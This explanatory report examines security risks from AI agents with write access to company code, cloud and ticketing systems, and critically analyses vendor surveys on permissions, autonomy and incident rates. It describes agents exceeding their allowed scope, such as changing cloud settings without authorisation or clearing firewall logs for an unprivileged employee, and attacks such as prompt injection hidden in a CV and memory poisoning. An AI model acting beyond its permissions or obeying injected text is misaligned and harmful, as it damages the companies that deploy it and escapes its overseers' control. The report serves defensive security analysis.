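# Security risks from AI agents with write access to company code, cloud and ticketing systems

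## What write access lets an AI agent do

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. The model itself only produces text, and the tools turn some of that text into operations on other computer systems, such as a database search or an edit to a file. An agent has write access to a system when its permissions let it create, change or delete things there.

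Companies now give AI agents write access to their source code, their cloud systems (the rented servers, databases and networks their services run on) and their ticketing systems, such as Jira, Linear or ServiceNow, where staff record and assign requests, faults and tasks. Agents often make changes without a person approving each one. An agent may do damage because it misreads its task or because an outsider manipulates it. In both cases, the agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do.

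### How an agent acts

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A run starts when a person gives the agent a task or when an event, such as a new ticket or an alarm, triggers it. Software around the model then combines the developer's standing instructions, the task and a description of each available tool into one long text. The model reads this text and writes a continuation.

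When the model's output is a tool request, such as opening a file, the surrounding software sends the request to the relevant system. It also sends a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is acting and what they may do. The system checks the credential and carries out the request. The software then adds the result, as text, to what the model has already read, and the model writes its next output from there. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something outside stops it.

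The receiving system checks the credential, not the reasoning behind the request, so it cannot distinguish a deletion based on a sound diagnosis from one based on a misunderstanding. Agents also insert data from tools and memory into the model's context window, the text the model works from at a given moment. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools can send potentially arbitrary instructions to the model this way. Even a read-only tool can therefore expose the model to instructions written by someone else.

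### Writes to code, cloud and tickets

Companies keep source code in a repository, which stores every past version. Programmers usually commit (record) a set of changes to a branch, a copy separate from the main version, and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. After the merge, a build pipeline (often called "CI/CD") tests, packages and releases the software. A write to code can therefore be a commit to a branch that no customer ever runs, a merge that reaches every customer, or a change to the pipeline's configuration, which affects every later release.

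GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent push to a single branch and does not let it approve or merge a pull request. It also has an approval step for the agent's pipeline runs, which can be skipped. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that these runs may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions, depending on the configuration. Code that the agent has only proposed may therefore run with the pipeline's credentials.

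An agent with write access to a cloud account can create, reconfigure or delete running resources. Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in services on its cloud and, according to Microsoft, can execute any action available through Azure's command line. Those actions include restarting a service and, if the agent's permissions allow it, deleting a database. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a comparable DevOps Agent. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for changes to customers' resources that a human operator has approved.

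Write access to tickets may be riskier than it looks. According to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, an agent can change the labels, type and fields of an issue (GitHub's word for a ticket), assign it to someone, or close it. If an agent wrongly closes a report of a security fault, the fault may be overlooked. Since August 2026, a comment on an issue or pull request has also been able to start an agent (GitHub, 2026), so an agent that can only comment might start one that can change code.

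AWS's DevOps Agent can reach code, cloud and ticketing systems if its owner connects all of them. The AWS *Document history* has an entry for 20 November 2026 on the agent's expanded actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty.

The harm from a bad write depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, classifies a commit to a repository as reversible and a control command to a chemical plant as irreversible. But a commit is reversible only until something runs the code. A programmer can restore the old version of a file in seconds, but cannot take back a password that the new version has already sent elsewhere.

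### Permissions and autonomy

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each action. A company can set the two independently, but people often confuse them because more powerful agents tend to get more freedom.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a decision by the agent's designer. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little power but a great deal of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has a lot of power but little autonomy. Zheng and colleagues draw a comparison with employment, where a person may be fully able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. The level scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous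 AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates permission to take part in an action from the freedom to proceed alone, and reserves its top level for agents that can also delegate authority to other agents.

Two scales give four combinations:

| | A person approves each change | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow permissions** | An agent can only relabel tickets, and an employee accepts or declines each label | The same agent applies its labels without asking |
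| **Wide permissions** | A cloud agent can reconfigure or delete servers, and an operator approves each operation | The same cloud agent reconfigures and deletes without asking |

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also distinguishes permissions, which it calls "agency", from autonomy, but it sorts agents into four classes in which both rise together, from none to full. It has no class for agents with more of one than the other, which is a weakness because a company moving towards autonomy will often pass through such a stage. The Azure agent, for example, has one setting for permissions and another, the run mode, for autonomy. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds of event where they always approve to Autonomous mode, which leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

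Approval requirements also differ in how strictly they are enforced. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a hands-on account of the AWS agent, quotes AWS's documentation describing the agent's role as a "ceiling" on its permissions. An operator must approve each action within that limit, and the agent's session then covers only the approved operation. The approvals for GitHub issues are much weaker. An agent with permission to change issues can skip the proposal and make the change directly, so GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". A company's report that a person approves its agent's changes therefore doesn't show whether the agent could make them without approval.

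### Borrowed identity and the confused deputy

An agent needs an identity to make any tool request. Some agents have their own. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an identity that Azure creates automatically for each agent, with either Reader or Privileged access. Others act through an employee's account or an account that several programs share. According to Microsoft, the Azure agent can also act on a user's behalf, by asking for temporary access when its own identity lacks a permission.

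Letting an agent use an employee's account is convenient because the account already works everywhere the employee does. But the agent may also get permissions its task doesn't need, and its actions may appear in the logs as ordinary activity by a trusted account. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such logs delay detection, and that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged or share them among several agents. Attributing an agent's work to a person can still be useful. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* states that code pushed by an automation (a standing task that starts the agent on a schedule or after an event) counts as the work of whoever created the automation, so that person cannot approve it.

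The underlying problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. The compiler, which translated source code into machine code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

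The user had exploited an authority that only the compiler held. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it drew some authority from the person running it and some from its own licence, and had no way to keep the two apart. Security specialists now use "confused deputy" for any case in which someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case involving an AI agent. A company gives the agent write access across its file systems so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

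### Prompt injection and data poisoning

The Tymshare user had to know the name of a particular file, but ordinary prose can be enough to misdirect a language model. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material for its task but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system.

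Older systems also mixed data with commands. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling. Moving the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed this. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from a web form could run as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed it by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database can never run that text as a command.

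Developers cannot make such a separation in a language model. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The owner's instruction, the customer's message and the contents of a file are all tokens in one sequence. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, and both measures make an attack harder. But the marks are also text, and training only makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions. David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is. If so, a company has to plan for injections that succeed, and limiting what the agent can do matters more than filtering what it reads.

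Data poisoning happens further in advance, when someone plants false or malicious material in a model's training data or in what an agent stores and later relies on. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term for training data, while AWS describes memory poisoning, in which false information corrupts an agent's decisions across many sessions and users. Data poisoning can overlap with prompt injection. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* mentions an optional memory in which the agent keeps details it has worked out about a repository. If an agent with such a memory saved a misleading sentence from a ticket, a single prompt injection would also become memory poisoning.

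### From a customer's ticket to a release

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, keeps its code in a private GitHub repository, and has an automation that attempts a fix for each new bug report. A customer complains that invoices print the month before the day. The complaint is genuine, and nobody intends any harm.

| Step | Outside text that enters | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
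| A support employee copies the complaint into a new issue in the code repository | The customer's message | The employee can reword it or hold it back |
| The new issue starts the agent, which labels it as a bug | None beyond the message | A colleague can decline the label, if the agent holds it for review |
| The agent reads the code, including a date library by outside programmers | The library's comments and documentation | Staff can follow the session log, but the agent does not wait for them |
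| The agent corrects one line on its own branch and opens a draft pull request | None | Staff can comment on the draft or close it |
| The pipeline tests the change | Messages from outside packages, if the agent reads the results | An employee must start the run, by default |
| An employee merges the change | Any outside text that reviewers paste into comments | The employee can refuse |
| The pipeline builds and releases the new version | Outside packages that the build downloads | An operator can stop the release, if the company requires approval for it |

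By default, an automation ignores issues from people without write access to the repository, though a GitHub setting can allow them. In this example, the issue passes the check because an employee opened it, even though the customer wrote the text. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as comments that a web page would not display, before the agent reads an issue. This makes the employee's review useful, because the agent does not receive hidden passages that the employee could not have seen. The filter does not remove misleading text that is visible.

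The test run waits for an employee's approval because the pipeline may hold credentials. This slows the work, and since March 2026 GitHub has let a repository's administrators remove the requirement. The merge is harder to automate because the Copilot agent cannot perform it. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who requested the change, so a colleague must also review it. Without such a rule, only one person may review the change before it is merged.

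A company can remove each of these checks to move faster. It can have the ticketing system forward customers' messages automatically, let the tests start by themselves, and replace Copilot with an agent that has permission to merge. If it also released every merged change automatically, the corrected date would reach customers without anyone at the company reading the complaint, the code or the test results.

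## What firms report about agents' access and autonomy

Most evidence about how companies set up their agents comes from surveys of managers and security staff. Security vendors paid for many of these surveys, and nobody checked respondents' answers about their own organisations against the systems themselves. The results also depend heavily on wording. An agent that "interacts with" a cloud account may only read its logs, and a company that "allows or plans" unreviewed changes may not have made any yet.

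### Systems that agents can change

In early 2026, 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals answered the question "Which internal systems do your AI tools/agents have write access to?" for Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, which the network security company Netskope supported. They most often named collaboration software (53%), email (40%) and customer data platforms (27%). Fewer named code repositories (25%), cloud infrastructure (13%) or identity providers (8%), the systems that create a company's user accounts and control what each can do. Another 29% said their AI tools had read-only access.

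These figures include AI tools other than agents. In the same survey, 33% of respondents had agents in limited or large-scale production, and another 23% reported "shadow" use, in which staff run agents without the IT department's knowledge. These groups total 56%, but 71% of respondents gave AI tools write access to at least one system. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 15% reported write access without having any agents outside a test environment. They may have been thinking of simpler tools, such as an email assistant that saves drafts.

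The survey may also miss some access, because only 6% of respondents had complete visibility of their organisation's AI activity and people can't report permissions they don't know about. The question also groups very different permissions together. A company counts towards the 25% whether its coding agent can push to one branch of one repository or merge changes into any product.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) covers AI agents specifically, but not write access. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for the report. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. The survey found that agents interacted with internal applications at 56% of organisations, SaaS (supplier-hosted software used over the internet)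 at 49%, cloud infrastructure at 44% and build pipelines at 35%.

"Interaction" covers reading as well as writing, so an agent that only checks whether a build has passed would count. With only 228 respondents, chance alone could move a figure near 50% by about 6.5 percentage points either way, even if the sample were random. The answers are also inconsistent, since 18% of respondents used no agents at all but only 15% had none in production. An organisation without agents has none in production, so some respondents must have misread or skipped a question.

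The two surveys differ most on cloud infrastructure, where 44% reported interaction and 13% reported write access. Many agents may only read there, for example to look for the cause of a fault. But the surveys had different respondents, so the difference between the figures is not the share of companies with read-only agents. Broader questions provide even less information about permissions. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 72% use agents for IT operations and DevOps (the combined work of building and running software), which could mean anything from summarising alarms to restarting servers.

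Neither Cybersecurity Insiders nor the Alliance gives a figure for ticketing systems. Companies often use Jira and ServiceNow as SaaS products, so some respondents may have counted them as SaaS or collaboration software, but the results don't show how many. The nearest figure is for security tasks that companies often handle through tickets. Alger (2026), in *93% of Organizations Use or Plan to Use AI Agents*, describes a report in which 93% of organisations used or planned to use agents for password resets, remote network access or other sensitive security tasks. That figure combines use with plans, and resetting a password changes an identity system, not a ticketing system. The lack of ticketing data is a serious gap because a ticket can start an agent that writes code, as it did in the invoicing example.

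| System | AI tools or agents can write to it (Cybersecurity Insiders) | Agents interact with it (Baron) |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration software | 53% | 49% (all SaaS) |
| Email | 40% | No separate figure |
| Customer data or data platforms | 27% | 37% |
| Code repositories | 25% | No separate figure |
| Build pipelines | No figure | 35% |
| Cloud infrastructure | 13% | 44% |
| Identity providers | 8% | No separate figure |
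| Ticketing systems | No figure | No separate figure |

Code and cloud each have one direct estimate, which covers all types of AI tools. The only figure for build pipelines measures interaction.

### Borrowed accounts and excess permissions

The risk from write access also depends on whose credentials an agent uses. Baron asked how organisations represent an agent's identity when it acts, and respondents could choose several answers. The most common was an application or workload identity (52%), followed by a shared or generic service account (43%), a dedicated identity for the agent (36%) and a human user's identity (31%). These percentages count organisations rather than agents, so a company is included in the 31% even if only one of its agents uses an employee's account.

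Among Baron's respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need for their tasks (53% "somewhat" and 21% strongly). The statement was about agents in general, so a respondent could agree without having found an over-privileged agent at work. Aembit also had a commercial interest in the answer. When asked more specifically how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% of respondents answered "often", 33% "sometimes" and 29% "rarely or never", while 19% were unsure. Inheritance is only one way for an agent to get too much access, but the 19% figure for "often" is probably a better guide to respondents' own experience than the 74%.

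At 23% of organisations in Baron's survey, an agent's access typically depended on the permissions of the person making the request, compared with 18% where it depended on the agent's own permissions. Limiting an agent to the requester's permissions can prevent a confused deputy problem, in which someone uses the agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. In the Australian Signals Directorate's firewall example, the agent could not have cleared the logs if it had held only the requesting employee's permissions. This limit offers little protection when the requester is an administrator, because the agent can then do almost anything.

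Many companies deploy AI agents without first checking thoroughly for excess permissions. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers who manage Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Censuswide conducted the survey for Syskit, which sells tools for governing Microsoft 365 (Syskit, 2026). Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools. The article's title slightly overstates this finding, since the rest include organisations that did a partial review. The survey also found that 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

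Poireault also found that 41% of organisations left some SharePoint sites (shared collections of files and pages) open to all staff. Such a setting may go unnoticed for years if nobody looks for the files, but an AI tool that searches everything its user can open will find them. This is mainly a risk from read access. The survey concerned office documents, not code or cloud systems, so the 43% can't be applied to companies' coding agents, which different teams often manage.

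### Changes without a person's approval

The highest figures for autonomy come from broad questions. Illumio, which sells software for dividing company networks into isolated segments, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that 70% of them now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Those actions could range from minor ones, such as closing duplicate alarms, to consequential ones, such as deploying code.

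Fewer respondents accepted autonomy when Illumio asked about particular tasks. In *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that 32% were comfortable with AI running security investigations without human review, 29% with unsupervised code changes and 26% with AI granting or revoking access. Zorz describes the willingness more broadly, saying that roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment (the live systems that customers use) without anyone checking its work, though these figures don't show how many already do.

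Illumio's closest figure for actual practice covers only part of its sample. According to Lagonsin, 56% of respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, and 47% of that group permitted autonomous AI actions in production. That is about 26% of all respondents, but the full share may be higher because some of the other respondents may permit such actions too.

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat produced a similar figure for current practice. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes the survey, which covered 140 people in August 2026. Of these, 27% said their organisations already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation, and 20% said theirs were building systems that would allow it within a year. Another 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% had no autonomous agents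 and 2% were unsure. The article's headline figure is much higher, at 56%, because it combines the first two groups and excludes organisations with no autonomous agents. This exclusion raises the two groups' shares to 32% and 24%.

In July, the combined figure was 75%. A fall of 19 points in a month is surprising because companies seldom redesign their release process that quickly. Much of the fall could reflect plans that were abandoned or postponed, with little change in what agents do. The share of respondents at agent-using organisations who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, a statistically significant increase.

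The mix of respondents also changed, with final decision-makers on AI purchases rising from 44% of the sample in July to 53% in August. That should have raised the combined figure, because they were more permissive than the whole sample in both months, at 88% in July and 61% in August. Other differences between the samples could still explain the fall. Each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and a significance test cannot correct for that.

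An earlier survey wave adds to the doubt about the trend. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported that two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed deployment or were building towards it, so the share seems to have risen and then fallen within a few months. The article also refers to "deploying agent changes", which could mean changes that an agent makes or updates to the agent itself. A company may release a new version of a customer service agent after automated tests but refuse to let any agent alter its servers.

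*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes the largest survey, which is also the least informative about AI agents. The market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. Between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, had systems that could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval.

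The types of AI included predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which repeats preset steps. Neither needs a language model, and most ordinary software acts within defined rules without routine review. The respondents were managers describing their own teams, so, as Pogorelec notes, the figures show what they believe is running. Their dissatisfaction is clearer, as 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control its use of AI.

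The figures are much lower for important work. HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at companies on the Global 2000 list of the world's largest, and only 7% operated AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by AWS and the automation company Workato, only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously (Fortune, 2025), though that survey is now more than a year old.

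Security teams seem cautious too. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their security operations, including taking some steps to fix a problem, while 70% required human approval. Among executives, the share allowing independent action was 18%, which suggests that seniority affects how people answer.

In a survey by ConductorOne, which sells identity management software, 95% of 508 American IT and security leaders said they relied on agents to perform at least one IT or security task autonomously (Techstrong.it). A single trivial task would have been enough for a yes. The cloud services company Caylent found that 98% of enterprise leaders would allow autonomous changes in production "provided the right safeguards are in place" (Millares, 2026, *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*). Someone who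 thinks no existing safeguard is good enough could still agree with that.

| Condensed wording | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow autonomous production changes with the right safeguards | 98% | Millares |
| Rely on agents for at least one autonomous IT or security task | 95% | Techstrong.it |
| Let AI take decisions or actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% | Zorz |
| Have AI that works without routine review or without approval | 54–59% | Pogorelec |
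| Allow some unreviewed production changes or are building towards them (agent users only) | 56% | Plumb |
| Are comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised | 29% | Lagonsin |
| Already allow some unreviewed production changes (all respondents) | 27% | Plumb |
| Let AI act independently in security operations | 14% | Darktrace |
| Run AI with high autonomy in critical workflows | 7% | HFS Research |
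| Fully trust agents to run core processes | 6% | Fortune |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that about a quarter of organisations let AI make some changes to live systems unchecked. The estimate is weak because it relies on responses from self-selected VentureBeat readers and a calculation from part of Illumio's sample. Neither source shows how large those changes are, or whether the AI has permission to make larger ones.

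Few surveys measure how agents' autonomy varies with the importance of the action. Baron comes closest, reporting that 53% of organisations use human approval or review for high-impact or sensitive agent actions. The other 47% don't necessarily let agents take such actions alone, since some have no agents and others may block those actions. The survey question also doesn't establish whether agents at the 53% could act without approval, as they can with GitHub's approvals for issues.

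### Visibility and the ability to audit

If nobody approves an agent's changes in advance, a company depends on finding bad ones afterwards. In the Illumio survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz reports both figures). At least 35% therefore claimed visibility but could not audit every action.

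The two answers are compatible because a security team may know that an agent can reach a code repository, and even see when it connects, without having a record of each file it changed. Knowing about the agent's access and connections may be enough for day-to-day supervision, but after an incident investigators need the detailed record to work out what the agent did and which changes to undo.

Estimates of visibility vary as widely as estimates of autonomy. Poireault reports that 91% of the Microsoft 365 decision-makers were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by the data security company Rubrik claimed full visibility of the agents in their environments, and that Rubrik's own report described even that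 figure as a likely overestimate. The 6% figure from the Cybersecurity Insiders survey is for a stricter standard, which was seeing all AI activity, including prompts, uploads and the requests that programs send one another. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how strictly each survey defined visibility.

Poireault's article also shows that respondents can be less confident when asked about a concrete task. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% said they could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% said it would take a day or longer. These answers are self-reported too, and they concern access in general, not agents' actions. But estimating how long a report would take requires respondents to at least think about where the information is.

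Borrowed accounts make an audit harder even when the logs are complete, because the logs may not show who or what was using the account. In Baron's survey, 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, but this may overstate the problem, since that group could include people who can usually tell the difference. In the same survey, 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% agreed strongly.

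Audits review agents' actions only after they happen, and few organisations can reliably prevent risky ones. Cybersecurity Insiders asked organisations whether they could stop a risky AI-driven action, such as an agent deleting a repository, before it happened. Only 9% said they could, and 24% could prevent some actions but not all. Another 35% would see the action only in the logs afterwards, and 32% had no visibility into agents' actions. The report's summary counts 91% as discovering an agent's actions only after the event, but this includes the 24% with partial prevention, and the share with no prevention is 67%.

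A company that can neither watch every action nor stop a bad one can still limit what its agents are able to do. Of Illumio's respondents, 69% considered restricting AI's access more important than trying to foresee every threat. But only 25% named explicitly defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Zorz finds this odd, because a list of permitted actions can work even when the agent ignores its instructions.

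The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because containment from outside the AI, which also limits access, ranked near the top, along with human oversight and constraints built into the AI itself. The question allowed only two choices, so some of the other 75% may have such a list but consider it less important. Still, only 22% of the organisations in Poireault's article had a formal policy on what AI agents may access. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that companies find it hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt work that it has made easier. He said they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely get round to it.

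## What firms report about incidents, and why the figures differ

In surveys published in 2026, the share of organisations reporting a security incident involving an AI agent ranged from 47% to 88%. Much of that variation comes from what each survey counted as an incident. Some included suspected incidents or near misses, and one counted any time an agent went beyond its intended scope, whether or not it caused harm.

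The highest figure, 88%, comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing the connections between programs. It is the share of firms that had experienced or suspected a security or data privacy incident involving an agent in the previous twelve months (CIO Dive, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys five days apart in April. Its survey for Token Security found that 65% of respondents had had an incident in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which reports its survey for Zenity, gives 47% for incidents and 53% for organisations whose agents had exceeded their intended permissions.

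Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed technology leaders for the security vendor Cequence. TechInformed reports that 65% of them had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found that 59% of respondents had a confirmed or suspected incident. In a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, 54% reported a confirmed incident or a near miss.

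| Survey | Who paid, and what they sell | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Gravitee (gateway for agents' connections) | 919 executives and technical staff | Confirmed or suspected security or privacy incident, past 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security (identity management for agents) | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow, past 12 months | 65% |
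| EMA | Cequence (gateway that checks agents' actions) | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Teleport | Teleport (access management for infrastructure) | 205 infrastructure security leaders, December 2025 | Confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| VentureBeat | VentureBeat (news site) | 107 enterprises | Confirmed incident or near miss | 54% |
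| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity (security platform for agents) | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | The same 445 | Security incident involving an AI agent, past 12 months | 47% |

Chance could explain the gaps between Teleport's 59% and the incident figures just above and below it, but not the gap between 47% and 88%. Even a random sample of about 200 can be off by almost 7 percentage points either way, and one of 107 by more than 9.

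None of these figures covers only agents that can change code, cloud systems or tickets. Teleport comes closest because it asked about infrastructure, but its definition of "AI in infrastructure" includes both chat tools that search company documents and systems that only detect faults.

### Suspicions, near misses and confirmed harm

Three of the surveys separate confirmed or damaging incidents from suspicions and near misses, and the stricter figures are much lower. Teleport's 59% consists of 35% with confirmed incidents and 24% with suspicions they couldn't prove. EMA's 65% consists of 29% who reported measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who caught a near miss. No-Code IRL's 54% consists of 18% with confirmed incidents and 36% with near misses. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), which used an older survey of 160 leaders from August and September 2025,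 found a rate similar to the stricter figures, with one in five organisations having had at least one breach related to an agent.

By these counts, between about a fifth and a third of organisations report a confirmed or harmful incident, which is still a lot for a technology many of them adopted recently.

Suspected incidents should carry some weight too, because shared accounts can make a real incident hard to prove. In Teleport's survey, 7% of respondents didn't know how often AI changed their infrastructure without human review. Some suspected incidents will turn out to have another cause, and some real ones will go unnoticed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

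A near miss is good evidence that an agent tried to do something wrong and that a person or a control stopped it. Adding near misses to incidents makes sense for judging how agents behave, but not how much damage they do.

Scope violations are an even looser category. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one of them for a quote. Few companies would call that a security incident. The same article describes an agent that resolves IT tickets and changes cloud settings without authorisation while trying to fix a fault, and the 53% figure counts both kinds of violation equally.

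In both examples, the agent's intended permissions differed from its actual ones. An agent can exceed its intended permissions only if somebody gave it wider ones, or if it found another credential or a flaw in the system. The 53% therefore partly measures how companies set up access.

In the Zenity survey, 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, and 53% answered "occasionally or sometimes". The other 39% could include organisations where violations are rare and respondents who didn't know. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, counted everyone outside the 8% when he concluded that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

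The figures also change as people repeat them. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives Gravitee's 88% as the share of organisations that reported incidents, omitting the word "suspected". No-Code IRL credits VentureBeat's 54% to Gravitee, whose own figure is 88%. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* treats EMA's 29% for measurable impact as a share of the 65% of companies with out-of-scope actions, which would be only 19% of the whole sample. But EMA's exact shares, 29.2% and 35.6%, add up to that 65% after rounding, so both must be shares of all respondents.

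### Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance

The Alliance's two surveys are the closest available comparison. Both ran online among IT and security professionals and asked about incidents over a year. Each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Yet 65% reported incidents in one survey and 47% in the other. That 18-point gap is well beyond the sampling error, which is about 6.5 points either way for a difference between samples of this size.

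A real rise in incidents is unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap. Zenity's respondents answered in September and November 2025 and Token Security's in January 2026, so the twelve-month periods they described overlap by at least eight months. For a rise in incidents alone to explain the gap, about a third of the organisations that had not had an incident would have had to suffer one within two to four months.

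The wording probably matters more. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), written for Token Security, describes the 65% as incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow". An autonomous workflow might be a script that copies files between two systems every night, with no language model in it. Respondents to the Token Security survey could count failures of such scripts, but the Zenity figure should exclude them because it covers incidents involving an AI agent. The samples may also differ. The Alliance says only that both came from organisations of various sizes and locations, and one may have contained more organisations that use agents heavily.

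Simko stresses that the 65% covers only actual incidents, not near misses, and that no respondent reported an incident without material impact. Of the organisations that had an incident, 61% reported exposed or mishandled data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial costs. Data exposure therefore affected about 40% of the full sample, and financial costs about 23%. Simko's later remark that one in three enterprises reports financial losses is true only of those that had an incident.

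It is odd that all of the roughly 270 organisations that had incidents reported material harm, since near misses outnumbered cases with measurable impact in EMA's survey. Respondents may have remembered only the harmful incidents. The list of impacts was also broad, since it included "incorrect or unintended actions inside business processes", which 41% chose. Almost any mistake by an agent fits that description, so "material impact" may not mean very much here.

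### Who answered and who paid

The choice of respondents can affect the figures as much as the wording. In Teleport's survey, 84% of financial services companies and 79% of software companies had a confirmed or suspected incident, compared with 40% in retail and 36% in media and entertainment. A sample with many banks will therefore produce a higher average than one with many shops. According to Shadow AI Watch, telecommunications and financial services made up 44% of Gravitee's sample.

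The figures also depend on how much companies have used agents. EMA included companies that were still evaluating agents, some of which may have had few chances to see one go wrong. Large companies run more agents, so they are more likely to have at least one incident even if each agent is equally safe. All the surveys count affected organisations rather than incidents per agent, so a rising figure could reflect wider use of agents that are no more dangerous than before.

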